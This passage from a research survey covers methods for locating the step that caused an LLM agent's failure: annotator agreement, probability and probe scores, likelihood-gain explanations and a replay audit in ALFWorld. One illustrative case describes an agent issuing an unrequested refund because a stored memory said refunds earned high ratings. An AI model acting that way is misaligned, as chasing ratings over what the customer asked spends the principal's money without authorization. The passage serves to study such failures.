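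People also find these runs hard. When two annotators independently read the same long run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of the time their choices were more than 20 steps apart. A method that perfectly reproduced one annotator's choices would therefore disagree with the other annotator on most of these runs. Some of this disagreement may come from the runs themselves, since a failure with several contributing steps has no single correct answer. Experts later settled the disagreements and dropped 60 runs that remained unclear or poorly supported.

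### Scores from inside the model

Other methods compute a score for each step from the model's probabilities or internal activity, instead of asking a model to name a step. The simplest score is the agent's confidence, which is the probability it gave to the action it took. A more elaborate method adds the run's outcome to the model's input, recomputes the probability of each recorded action, and gives more credit to the more probable ones.

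One reason to doubt both scores is that probability measures how typical an action is, and a typical action can be harmless, helpful or disastrous. If an agent issues a refund in 95 of 100 draws, the refund has a high probability whether or not it loses the money.

A model's activations may contain more information about the step than its answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to pick out the annotated step. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the probe was right on 47.6% of the shorter Who&When runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. They conclude that models encode the answer but fail to state it. The comparison isn't quite even, because the probe was trained on labelled runs and the prompted model wasn't. The probe might partly have learned where this benchmark's annotators tend to put the error.

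Scores of this kind often peak too late in a run. A plausible but wrong tool argument can lead to a string of error messages and failed retries, all of which look more suspicious than the argument itself. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, correct for this by passing suspicion backwards:

$$\tilde S_i=S_i+\gamma B_i.$$

$S_i$ measures how far the activations at step $i$ depart from patterns common across many failed runs. $B_i$ is the average score of the later steps, weighted by the model's attention to step $i$ when it reads them, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the method found the annotated step in 47.6% of the algorithm-generated runs and 34.5% of the hand-crafted ones, similar to the results of much larger judges. Computing the scores requires no step labels, although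 the researchers used some to choose the settings. Attention, like DeFA's arrows, is evidence that a later step used an earlier one, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the earlier step had been different.

A step score can be highly repeatable and still depend on how it is computed. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Agent Step Value*, scored steps in medical question answering by how much each one moved an evaluator towards a target answer. The sign of the score changed in 0.3% of comparisons when they repeated a measurement in the same way, but in 48.3% when they presented the same step to the evaluator differently, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. Their evidence suggests that text generated for one of the presentations contained claims of support for the answer before the agent had retrieved any, which made the retrieval look less useful.

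### Why the agent took an action

Likelihoods can answer a different question, which is what led an agent to a particular action. *The Why Behind the Action* gives the model the history one piece at a time and computes how probable the recorded action $a$ is after each piece:

$$g_i=\log p(a\mid C_1,\dots,C_i)-\log p(a\mid C_1,\dots,C_{i-1}).$$

The pieces $C_i$ are messages, thoughts, tool results and retrieved memories. A large gain $g_i$ means the action became much more likely once the model had read piece $i$. The calculation requires access to the model's probabilities but no continuations.

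In one example, a customer asks about a delayed shipment and the agent issues a refund. A method that looks for failures would find nothing, because no tool returned an error and the customer might well be pleased. The likelihoods point to a stored memory that earlier refunds earned high ratings.

This resembles an impulse response with the action as the outcome, and the gains add up along the run as step effects do. But $p$ is the probability that the agent would take this exact action immediately, whereas a step value covers everything it might do later. Suppose the probability of an immediate refund is 0.001 after the customer's message, 0.02 after the memory and 0.90 after the agent writes "I will issue a refund". The gains are 3.0 for the memory and 3.8 for the written thought. The thought scores higher even if the memory had already made an eventual refund almost certain. The sentence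 "Therefore, the answer is no" in the experiments of Macar and colleagues would score highly for the same reason.

The method then scores the sentences inside an important piece. It adds the loss in log probability from removing a sentence to the log probability with only that sentence left, measured against the full text. The full text cancels from this sum:

$$\phi(s)=\log p(a\mid s\text{ alone})-\log p(a\mid\text{everything except }s).$$

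A sentence scores highly if it would prompt the action by itself and the rest of the text would not.

The researchers tested the method on eight runs that they had designed, and mostly checked whether the highlighted text made sense. In one run, an assistant told to be frugal recommends a $1,000 chair after the user says that an expensive laptop paid for itself, and the user's remark about the laptop gets the highest score. The explanations are plausible, but eight cases are too few to show how often the method is right. The formula also doesn't include the run's outcome, so it can explain why the agent issued a refund, even in a successful run, but not whether the refund affected how the run ended.

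### The ALFWorld audit

Haiyue Zhang's *Credit Without Ground Truth* compares attribution scores that take little compute with replay. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. The paper measures an action's effect as the success rate after that action minus the average success rate after four alternatives the agent could have chosen.

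The October 2026 revision reports 27,520 continuations from 172 fixed turns, in two independent banks. Each bank has 80 continuations per turn, with 16 for the original action and 16 for each of four alternatives. If replay were a precise reference, the two banks should have agreed closely.

They agreed fairly well on the size of the effects, with a Pearson correlation of 0.74 and an average difference of 0.056. They agreed much less on the order of the effects from smallest to largest, with a rank correlation of 0.33. Only 3 of the 172 effects were individually distinguishable from zero.

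A few large effects among many small ones can produce this pattern. Suppose one step in ten has an effect of 0.8, the other nine have none, and each measurement has a typical error of 0.05. Both banks will rank the same step first but order the other nine at random. The Pearson correlation will be about 0.96 and the rank correlation about 0.27. In the audit, the banks agreed better on the order of steps within a single run, although this could be measured for only some runs. Since 16 continuations can reveal only large effects, the other 169 turns may include moderate ones.

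The August version of the paper reported that no signal ranked steps better than the same scores shuffled among the steps of a run. The score that uses the known outcome had a median rank correlation of 0.02 with replay. It mostly tracked how probable the action had been beforehand (a correlation of 0.75), and knowing the outcome added nothing measurable.

The revision adds the two banks and concludes, more cautiously, that the judge's agreement with replay is small but positive, with a median rank correlation of 0.114 (95% interval 0.027 to 0.168). It is still unclear whether the judge agrees with replay more than its shuffled scores do, because the interval for the shuffled scores reached 0.117, which is above the judge's median. The 0.114 comes from the earlier data, which had as few as three re-runs per action, not from the new banks.

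Haiyue Zhang also tested whether the scores help to repair a run. Changing the action at a position chosen by score raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points over repeating the original action there. The gain was only 3.3 points over changing the action at a random position, with the same rule for choosing the new action, and was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Changing the action clearly helped, but the experiment didn't establish that the score was a good guide to where to change it, though the data would also fit a real advantage of several points.

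Two smaller tests were also inconclusive. The first compared different kinds of information for choosing the position. An apparent advantage of 7.5 points fell to 0.8, which could not be distinguished from zero, when the test was repeated on two fresh banks, although the repeat also allowed a wider choice of positions. The second used the scores in a short training experiment, where training with knowledge of the outcome was 1.6 points ahead of training without it at one checkpoint and 1.6 points behind at the next. In the first version of that experiment, only 7 of the 96 groups of training runs had any variation in reward, so the scores could make little difference.

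### A correct label, a large effect and a useful place to intervene

A step can be correctly labeled without having the largest effect, and neither property guarantees that it is the best step to repair. The example of the misread refund limit and the skipped check shows how these three properties differ.

| Question | Misreading | Skipped check |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the earliest error whose correction saves the run? | Yes | No |
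| How much did it raise the chance of failure? | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| How much would correcting it lower the chance of failure, compared with the placebo? | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The last row depends on what the agent does after the misreading. Even if the misreading isn't corrected, the agent still performs the check 70% of the time, so correcting it lowers the chance of failure only from 30% to 0. Once the agent has skipped the check, forcing it to perform the check lowers the chance of failure from 100% to 0. A judge that named the misreading would receive full credit on Who&When, but a developer who can add only one safeguard should put it at the check.

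A defect can also be labeled correctly but have made no difference to the outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study that identified 14 kinds of failure from the transcripts of 150 runs. One kind, a failure to verify results, was also frequent in successful runs, so someone who read only the failed runs could easily have mistaken it for the cause of those failures.

A diagnosis can be useful even if nobody has tested whether the step it names caused the failure. Deng and colleagues gave their diagnoses of failed spreadsheet tasks to a system that writes reusable instructions for agents. On 100 new tasks, the agents' success rate was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with instructions based on the system's own analysis of the failures. In the best case, it rose from 63% to 78%. This is good evidence that the diagnoses contain sound advice, but not that the named steps caused the original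 failures, because a general lesson about spreadsheets would help even if the diagnosis named the wrong step.

### Is replay a good enough reference?

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should test the claim by replay, or use a method that others have validated against replay. But if replay only partly reproduces its own ranking of steps, as the ALFWorld audit suggests, it may be unfair to grade other methods by it.

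Noise in the reference makes good methods look worse. Even a score that matched the true effects perfectly would have a correlation with one bank of only about the square root of the correlation between the banks, which is $\sqrt{0.74}\approx0.86$ for the sizes of the effects and roughly $\sqrt{0.33}\approx0.57$ for their order. *Credit Without Ground Truth* corrects its earlier results for this noise. The corrected interval for the judge runs from −0.08 to 0.53, so the judge could be useless or fairly good. The upper limit for the score that uses the known outcome is 0.17, which is low enough to call it a poor guide to step effects in this setting.

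Despite the objection, replay is still a better reference than the cheaper methods. If a replay restores the state correctly, running more continuations brings its estimates closer to the true effects. Asking a judge again doesn't correct a mistaken judgment about what would have happened. Zhang and Li's scores were almost perfectly repeatable, but their sign depended on the presentation.

However, steps with nearly equal effects will keep changing places in the ranking at any practical number of continuations. Replay also can't compare an action with alternatives that the agent never produces. In the audit, the Qwen agent failed to produce four distinct alternatives within 300 draws at 13.1% of turns, and a Llama agent failed at 26.8%. The Qwen agent's failures were mostly at turns where it was unusually certain of its action. Replay is therefore a sound reference for large effects and for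 averages such as the 8.5-point gain, but a poor one for a complete ranking of a run's steps.

Attribution methods that need less compute than replay can still reduce the amount of replay needed by suggesting where to begin. On the natural failures in CatchBench, the word-based ranker's top three suggestions included the annotated step 78% of the time, compared with 35% for three random steps. But annotated steps aren't necessarily those with the largest effects. A researcher who replays only the suggested steps won't find important ones that the method missed, so it makes sense to replay a few random steps as well.
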